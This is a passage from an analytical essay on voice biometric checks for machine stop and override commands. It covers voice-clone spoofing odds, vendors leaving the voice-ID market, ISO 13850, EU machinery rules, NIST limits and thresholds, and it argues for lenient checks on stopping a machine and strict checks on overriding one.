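How much voice adds depends on who is attacking. Suppose a thief has the operator's key and PIN. A voice check accepts 95% of the operator's attempts, 80% of clones and 0.1% of thieves who speak in their own voice. If a share *q* of thieves use a clone, the likelihood ratio of an accepted voice is

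0.95 / (0.8*q* + 0.001(1 − *q*)).

This is the number by which an accepted voice multiplies the odds that the speaker is the operator.

| Thieves who use a clone | Likelihood ratio of an accepted voice |
|---|---|
| None | 950 |
| 10% | about 12 |
| 50% | about 2.4 |
| All | about 1.2 |

If the key and PIN already make the odds 100 to 1 in the operator's favour, an accepted voice raises them to about 1,200 to 1 when a tenth of thieves use clones, but only to about 120 to 1 when all of them do. People who disagree about the value of voice as an extra factor may therefore just be imagining different thieves. Someone who planned to take over a particular drone probably has a clone ready, while a passer-by who finds a key probably doesn't.

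A refused voice can be more informative than an accepted one. If half of thieves use clones, the check refuses about 60% of all thieves but only 5% of the operator's attempts, so a refusal lowers the odds that the speaker is the operator about twelvefold. That is a good reason to call the operator back before carrying out a redirecting order. A refusal is this informative only in quiet conditions. If the check refused 37% of the operator's attempts, the rate Hernández Acosta and colleagues measured in traffic noise, a refusal would lower the odds by a factor of only about 1.6.

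The stronger position is therefore that a voice match should never be enough to redirect a system, but may help in deciding when to ask for more proof.

### What banks and voice companies do

Cloned voices have worried the banking industry for several years. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that US senators had questioned leading financial institutions about their plans to counter voice deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later called it "crazy" that some institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as authentication, since AI had "fully defeated that". He named no bank and gave no figures. His remark is consistent with the tests against cloned voices, but it goes too far if it also covers voice checks combined with other authentication factors.

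Some of the largest suppliers have left the voice biometrics market. Amazon's cloud division announced in May 2025 that it would end support for Voice ID, and Google removed references to Speaker ID from its website two months later (Mitchell, 2025, *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*). Mitchell described Microsoft as slowly retreating too.

These departures do not show that the companies had given up on voice authentication. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) describes Amazon directing its customers to Pindrop, a voice security specialist. In August 2026, Microsoft announced a new voice check for call centres, with general release planned for 15 September. According to Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), callers can enrol and verify their voices with either a human or an AI agent.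 A related Microsoft notice lists one-time passwords as optional, so some businesses may do without them.

Suppliers increasingly sell voice matching together with other checks. Biometric Update's *Competitors to collaborators* reports that Pindrop and the call-centre software company Nice have combined voice authentication with deepfake detection and analysis of the call signal. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, describes Pindrop and other companies adding fraud detection that continues throughout a call. This could catch an impostor who takes over after the real customer passes the check, but it needs a conversation, and an override command may last one second.

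According to Biometric Update, software from the Spanish company Veridas had to block every attack to pass an independent laboratory's level 1 test. This is a useful minimum standard, but a pass shows resistance only to the attacks the laboratory tried.

In *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare*, Pindrop urges US health agencies to encourage voice authentication in high-risk call centres, test it in their own and require detection of synthetic speech in others. Pindrop would benefit commercially if the agencies agreed, but its proposal pairs voice matching with synthetic speech detection, which is more cautious than relying on a voiceprint alone.

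Pindrop has also begun to address AI agents, arguing that businesses will need to verify who approved an agent's action and whether the approval was authentic, in addition to checking the software's credentials. Override commands raise a similar problem. But confirming that the approval was authentic would not have protected Fideuram, because its finance department had an authentic approval from Fideuram's chairman.

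## Error rates for stopping a system and for overriding it

Suppose a worker's sleeve catches in a conveyor and a colleague shouts "Stop". If a voice check wrongly refuses the command, the conveyor keeps pulling. If it accepts a prankster's "Stop", the conveyor stands idle until someone restarts it. For a command like "Full speed", wrongly accepting is the worse error, because it lets a stranger run the machine, while wrongly refusing only makes the operator repeat the command.

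| Command | Refusing the right person | Accepting the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Harm may continue | Usually, the system is out of use for a while |
| Redirecting override | The system carries on as before | An attacker may gain control |

A wrongly refused override can also do harm. If an automated pump is giving the wrong dose, the patient keeps receiving it until the doctor trying to correct it passes the check. But the doctor could stop the pump at once and prove their identity before changing the dose. A strict check on other overrides is more tolerable when stopping is easy and safe.

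A false alarm on Taiwan's high-speed railway illustrates the typical consequences of a false stop. At 11:23 pm on 5 April 2026, the control centre received an alarm that seemed to come from a maintenance radio, and three trains made emergency stops. Normal service resumed 20 minutes later, after inspections, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The company found all its own radios in place, and prosecutors suspect a student of imitating one. The article mentions no injuries and no biometric check.

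The trains had already stopped when the control centre questioned the caller, who gave contradictory answers. Stopping first makes sense because the delay does little harm and the alarm might be real. The control centre would need to question the caller before acting on a command to move a train.

### When stopping is dangerous

A false stop could kill people aboard an aircraft, which cannot halt in mid-air, or a patient who depends on a ventilator. Industrial plants can have a milder version of the problem. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that control physical processes, describes unexpected outages as unacceptable and notes that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead.

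Designers can sometimes solve this by changing what the command does. An emergency command on an aircraft could disconnect the autopilot and return control to the pilot. On a ventilator, it could set a fixed breathing rate and sound an alarm. A stranger who gave such a command would do limited harm, so it could remain easy to give. Shutting the ventilator down would need a much stricter check.

How much protection a command needs depends on what would happen if a stranger gave it at the worst possible moment. If the only harm would be lost time, the system can accept the command readily. If somebody could die, the command needs the same protection as an override that redirects the system, even if it is called "Stop".

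### Emergency-stop standards

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, is the main international standard for emergency stops on machines, and it gives priority to access. It requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, that the function be available at all times, and that it override every other function without impairing protections such as fire suppression. The person at the button must also not have to consider the consequences before pressing it, so the designer has to make sure in advance that stopping adds no new hazard, if necessary by programming a particular shutdown sequence.

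A biometric check fits these rules badly. Saying "Stop" is arguably a single action, but a stop function that rejects one genuine command in twenty is not available at all times. ISO also defines an emergency stop device as a manually operated control, so a voice command could supplement the button but not replace it. To prevent accidental stops, the standard provides for a protective shroud around the device, and guidance on the European Commission's website is meant to keep such shrouds from making the device harder to reach.

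The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which the European Commission expects to apply from 20 January 2027, has similar rules. Both texts exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

The regulation treats stop commands differently from other commands. If a machine has more than one control position, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. Remote-controlled mobile machines must respond only to signals from the intended control units. A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only with a direct or indirect view of its working area. That last rule limits the damage from a false command without relying on an identity check.

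Security guidance is also compatible with a stop that needs no authentication. NIST's guide to industrial systems states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable". It calls for strict access control that does not interfere with people operating the machine. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lets organisations choose actions that need no authentication if they document their reasons. Its example of a bypass is a physical switch protected against accidental or unmonitored use.

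A physical stop button has a form of access control, because only people who can reach it can press it. Letting anyone stop the machine is therefore reasonable in a factory hall, but risky if the system accepts stop commands over the internet, where that limit doesn't exist.

### What NIST requires and what it recommends

NIST's limits for biometric logins include both requirements and recommendations:

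| Limit | Status |
|---|---|
| FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group | Required |
| FNMR below 5% | Recommended |
| IAPAR below 7% | Recommended |
| No more than 5 failed attempts in a row, or 10 with attack detection that meets NIST's rules | Required |
| After that, a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt | Required |
| No more than 50 failed attempts in a row overall, or 100 with attack detection | Required |

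At the overall limit, the system must disable the biometric and offer another factor if the user already has one. Agencies may set lower limits. The guideline bars the use of voice, so for voice these limits are only a point of comparison.

All the numerical requirements in the table protect against impostors. The only limit that protects genuine users from refusal, the one on the false non-match rate (FNMR), is a recommendation, so a system could refuse 20% of genuine users and still meet every requirement. This is reasonable for a login, because NIST expects users to try again or use another method. For a stop command, accepting genuine users should take priority over keeping out impostors.

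In its August 2024 draft, NIST recommended a looser limit, an IAPAR below 15%. Meier, commenting for the face-recognition company FaceTec, urged NIST to require zero. Bringer argued that the tests miss the weaknesses of the best systems, and asked NIST to require security evaluations in which an evaluator actively searches for vulnerabilities.

The final version lowers the limit to 7% and names the evaluation methods that Bringer wanted. However, it only recommends testing resistance to attacks, which the draft required. The draft attracted about 2,000 comments, according to NIST's slides, so it is unclear how much influence these two had. FaceTec sells the kind of technology that a stricter limit would favour.

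Both figures match certification levels set by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* allows an IAPAR of 15% or 7%, depending on the level. The certified rates apply to a whole transaction, which can include several tries and should last no more than 30 seconds. A certified refusal rate of 5% can mean that 5% of genuine users fail even after several tries. An operator trying to stop a machine may not have 30 seconds, so the refusal rate for the first try is more useful.

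### Repeated attempts by an attacker

An IAPAR of 7% sounds low, but an attacker may get several chances. If each attempt succeeds 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.93ⁿ.

The table applies this to the numbers of attempts in NIST's caps.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 52% |
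| 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 99.9% |

An attacker spoofing a system at the 7% limit thus has a slightly better than even chance of success in the ten attempts before the first delay. The delays add only 45 minutes to the remaining 90 attempts. An ordinary impostor, at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, would have only about a 0.1% chance in ten attempts. NIST's caps make more sense for logins, because the attacker would also need the user's physical authenticator. An override that relied on the biometric alone would need a much lower cap, since even two spoofing attempts give the attacker a 13.5% chance of success.

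Real attempts are not independent. Suppose 7% of clones always pass and the rest never do. Playing the same clone ten times then gives a 7% chance of success, while playing ten different clones gives 52%. Some voices are also much easier to clone than others, as the WeChat test showed. If an operator's clones nearly always pass, the first attempt would probably succeed, so limiting the number of attempts would not help.

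A cap on consecutive failures can also miss an attacker who spreads attempts out over time. NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures after a successful login, so the count may return to zero each time the genuine operator gives a command. For an override, the system should also count failures over a longer period, such as a month, and report them to someone.

### Repeated attempts by the operator

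At an FNMR of 5%, the system refuses one in twenty genuine stop commands. If failures were independent, a second attempt would reduce refusals to 0.25% and a third to about 0.01%. This is the usual argument for tolerating a fairly high FNMR.

The argument fails when the same cause affects every attempt. Suppose that in 4% of emergencies noise makes the system refuse every command, and in the rest each attempt has a 1% chance of being refused. The overall FNMR is still about 5%, but in about 4% of emergencies the operator will not have stopped the machine after three attempts. Stress can have the same effect, because a frightened person who shouts the first command will probably shout the second too.

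Retries also take time. If each attempt takes two seconds, a vehicle moving at 5 metres per second travels another 10 metres before the operator can try again.

A lockout makes this much worse. At the 68% refusal rate that Hernández Acosta and colleagues measured for muffled speech, an operator would fail five times in a row about 15% of the time if the failures were independent, and more often if they were not. After the fifth failure, a system without attack detection that follows NIST's caps would make the operator wait 30 seconds before trying again to stop the machine.

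Someone else could also trigger the lockout deliberately by failing five times, leaving the operator without a working voice stop. NIST's catalogue of controls notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because they can cause this kind of denial of service. For a stop command, even a temporary lockout is too long. Repeated failures should raise an alarm but leave the command available.

### Requiring two people

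An organisation can require two authorised people to give the same order. If both checks have an IAPAR of 7% and an FNMR of 5%, and all errors are independent, an attacker who has to imitate both people succeeds in 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% of attempts. The system wrongly refuses the genuine pair in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of attempts. The reverse arrangement, in which either person's command is enough, has the opposite effect:

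| Rule | Spoofing succeeds | Genuine command refused |
|---|---|---|
| One authorised person | 7% | 5% |
| Both of two people | 0.49% | 9.75% |
| Either of two people | 13.5% | 0.25% |

The last row assumes that the attacker tries to imitate both authorized people and that both of them try to give the command. Requiring both people suits an override that redirects the system, while accepting either one suits a stop command. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker's chance of passing both checks rises from 0.49% to about 4.8%, which is still below the 7% chance of passing one person's check in a single attempt.

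The 0.49% figure is too low if the same software checks both people. A cloning method that fools the detector with one voice will often fool it with the other, which could bring the success rate closer to 7%. If one of the two people is helping the attacker, that person's own command passes 95% of the time, so the attack succeeds in about 6.7% of attempts. Using different kinds of check for the two people, such as a signed order from one and a fingerprint from the other, would make both checks less likely to fail together.

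NIST's catalogue recommends considering the risk of requiring two people's approval when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. The requirement is dangerous for a stop, because the second person may be away. The catalogue also suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, which would be practical for planned overrides such as restarting a plant.

### Why rare commands need more suspicion

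An operator looking at an accepted command wants to know what share of accepted commands are forged. That depends on how often genuine and spoofed commands occur, as well as on the error rates. With *g* genuine commands and *a* spoofed ones, an FNMR of 5% and an IAPAR of 7%, the forged share is

0.07*a* / (0.07*a* + 0.95*g*).

| Genuine commands | Spoofed commands | Accepted genuine | Accepted spoofed | Forged share |
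|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 950 | 0.7 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.7 | 7% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 42% |

With the same error rates, the system is very trustworthy in the first row and little better than a coin toss in the last. A warehouse robot that takes a thousand spoken orders a week may be close to the first row. A genuine order to hand a whole fleet of drones to a different controller might come once in several years, while attackers have strong reason to concentrate on forging one. The rarest and most powerful overrides therefore need separate confirmation, even if the biometric check is good.

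The rarity of genuine commands matters for stops too, mainly because people also say "stop" in ordinary speech. Suppose colleagues say the word 200 times a day within range of an open microphone. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the system would stop by mistake about once every 50 days. At 1 in 100, it would do so twice a day, and staff would probably look for a way to disable it.

### How many trials a claim needs

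An organisation should not rely on any of these rates until somebody has tested the system. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of error-free trials needed to support a limit of *p* with 95% confidence:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

The approximation is called the rule of three.

| Claim | Error-free trials needed |
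|---|---|
| IAPAR below 7% for one kind of attack | 42 |
| FNMR below 5% | 59 |
| FNMR below 1% | 299 |
| FNMR below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better | 29,956 |

A tester who sees any errors needs more trials to support the same claim.

FIDO reaches roughly the last figure with only 245 people by comparing each person with every other. That gives 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 comparisons, but they are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. If one person in 300 has a voice or fingerprint that many others match, a random group of 245 has about a 44% chance of including no such person, in which case the test would not reveal the problem.

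When errors occur, FIDO estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of both people and their attempts, which accounts for some of this dependence. But it requires only 80% confidence, so a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass about one time in five. In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, the system could make up to 23 errors and pass at 80% confidence, but only 17 at 95%.

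Comparing 245 operators with one another would give about 30,000 pairs, but few organisations have that many operators. Twelve operators give 66 pairs, and 66 comparisons without an error support a claimed false match rate (FMR) no lower than about 4.5%. Comparing each of the 12 operators' templates with recordings of 2,500 strangers would give 30,000 comparisons. The strangers should say the real command through the same kind of microphone as the operators. The small number of operators matters less in this test because theirs are the only templates the system has to protect. Results for each operator would also show whose voice is easiest to match.

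Refusals seem much easier to measure, because fifty-nine successful stops in a row would support an FNMR below 5%, and a site could collect that many in a few drills. But the drills would need to include shouting, masks and running machinery. FIDO tests people who know the system, have had a chance to practise and want to succeed, and its laboratories do not necessarily test surroundings that increase refusals. Such testing is adequate for unlocking a phone at home, but gives little idea of how the system would perform in an emergency.

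The main problem with spoofing tests is the range of attacks they cover, not the number of trials. Forty-two failed attacks with one speech generator support a claim about that generator on that equipment, but not about a generator released next year. FIDO tests at least fourteen kinds of attack and requires each to stay within the limit. This is better than averaging the results because an attacker can choose whichever kind works best, but it still covers only known attacks.

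The same reasoning applies to FaceTec's proposal of a zero IAPAR. No test could demonstrate it, because even after 1,000 failed attacks the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%. In practice, a tester would have to pass any system that blocked every attack in the test, so the result would depend heavily on how hard the tester tried.

### Deriving a threshold for each command

A threshold should reflect both the cost of each error and how often false commands occur, as the detection cost formula does for spoofed speech. Let *C*ᵣ be the cost of refusing a genuine command, *C*ₐ the cost of accepting a false one, and *R* the number of false attempts for each genuine one. Accepting a command is the better choice when its likelihood ratio is greater than

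(*C*ₐ / *C*ᵣ) × *R*.

Suppose refusing a genuine stop does 100 times as much harm as accepting a false one, and the system receives ten false stops for each genuine one. The required ratio of the score's probability for the operator to its probability for a stranger is then 1/100 × 10 = 0.1, so the system should accept a stop even when the score is nearly ten times as probable for a stranger. For an override that redirects the system, suppose accepting a false command does 100 times as much harm as refusing a genuine one, and false attempts are as common as genuine ones. The required ratio is then 100, a thousand times as high.

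The hypothetical scores from the discussion of shouting illustrate this. The operator's scores average 0.80 in normal speech and 0.60 when shouting, and ordinary impostors' scores average 0.45. Voice clones, which are added here, are assumed to average 0.72. All four sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. Ratios of 0.1 and 100 then correspond to thresholds of about 0.58 and 0.71.

| | Stop, threshold 0.58 | Override, threshold 0.71 |
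|---|---|---|
| Operator refused, normal voice | 0.3% | 13% |
| Operator refused, shouting | 42% | 91% |
| Ordinary impostor accepted | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| Clone accepted | 96% | 55% |

With separate thresholds, the system almost never rejects a calm operator's stop command, and it accepts override commands from very few ordinary impostors. But the lenient threshold for stopping still rejects 42% of shouted commands, and the strict threshold for overriding still accepts more than half of voice clones. Shouted commands score lower than clones, so adjusting the thresholds isn't a good solution to either problem. A threshold low enough to accept nearly all shouts would also accept nearly all clones and many ordinary impostors.

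The stop threshold also depends heavily on the microphone. Ten false stops for each genuine one might be realistic for a handset with a button that the operator holds while talking. If an open microphone picks up the word "stop" 200 times a day and a genuine stop occurs once a month, *R* is about 6,000. The required likelihood ratio then rises from 0.1 to 60, which is almost as strict as for the override. A voice stop in a busy room will therefore either trigger falsely often or dangerously refuse genuine commands. A physical button avoids this problem because people rarely press one during ordinary conversation.

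NIST requires a fixed threshold for biometric logins and prohibits adjusting it for different demographic groups. Using two thresholds, each fixed in advance for one type of command, seems compatible with the purpose of that rule, although NIST does not discuss this case.

### Settings for a stop and for an override

These calculations suggest different starting points for stop and override commands. The entries are judgements based on the assumption that the stop leads to a safe state.

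| Setting | Stop command | Redirecting override |
|---|---|---|
| When to check identity | After the system has stopped | Before the system acts |
| Main control | A button for anyone present | A physical key that signs the order |
| Role of a biometric | An additional way to stop | An additional factor |
| False match rate | As high as the site can tolerate in false stops | 1 in 10,000 or better |
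| Wrong refusals | As close to zero as possible, including under stress | 5% to 10% may be acceptable |
| Number of people | Any one | Two for the most powerful orders |
| After repeated failures | Raise an alarm, never lock out | Lock out after two or three, and raise an alarm |

Cancelling a stop should be treated as an override. Under ISO 13850, a stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. Under the European regulation, too, releasing the stop only permits a restart. A false restart could injure a technician who has reached into a halted machine, so the person restarting it should have to prove their identity even if anyone can stop it.

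A remote stop needs a different check because the sender could be anywhere. The receiver can verify a key stored in the operator's control unit, which takes a fraction of a second and works equally well when the operator is shouting. Such a check would probably have exposed the false alarm in Taiwan if every genuine radio had held a key. A thief who stole the unit could still stop the machine, but that risk is usually tolerable.

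For remote-controlled mobile machinery, the European regulation also requires an automatic stop when no validation signal arrives within a set time. Anyone who can block the signal can stop the machine without giving a command. On such a machine, a strict voice check on "Stop" would keep out few determined attackers, but the operator would still have to pass it.
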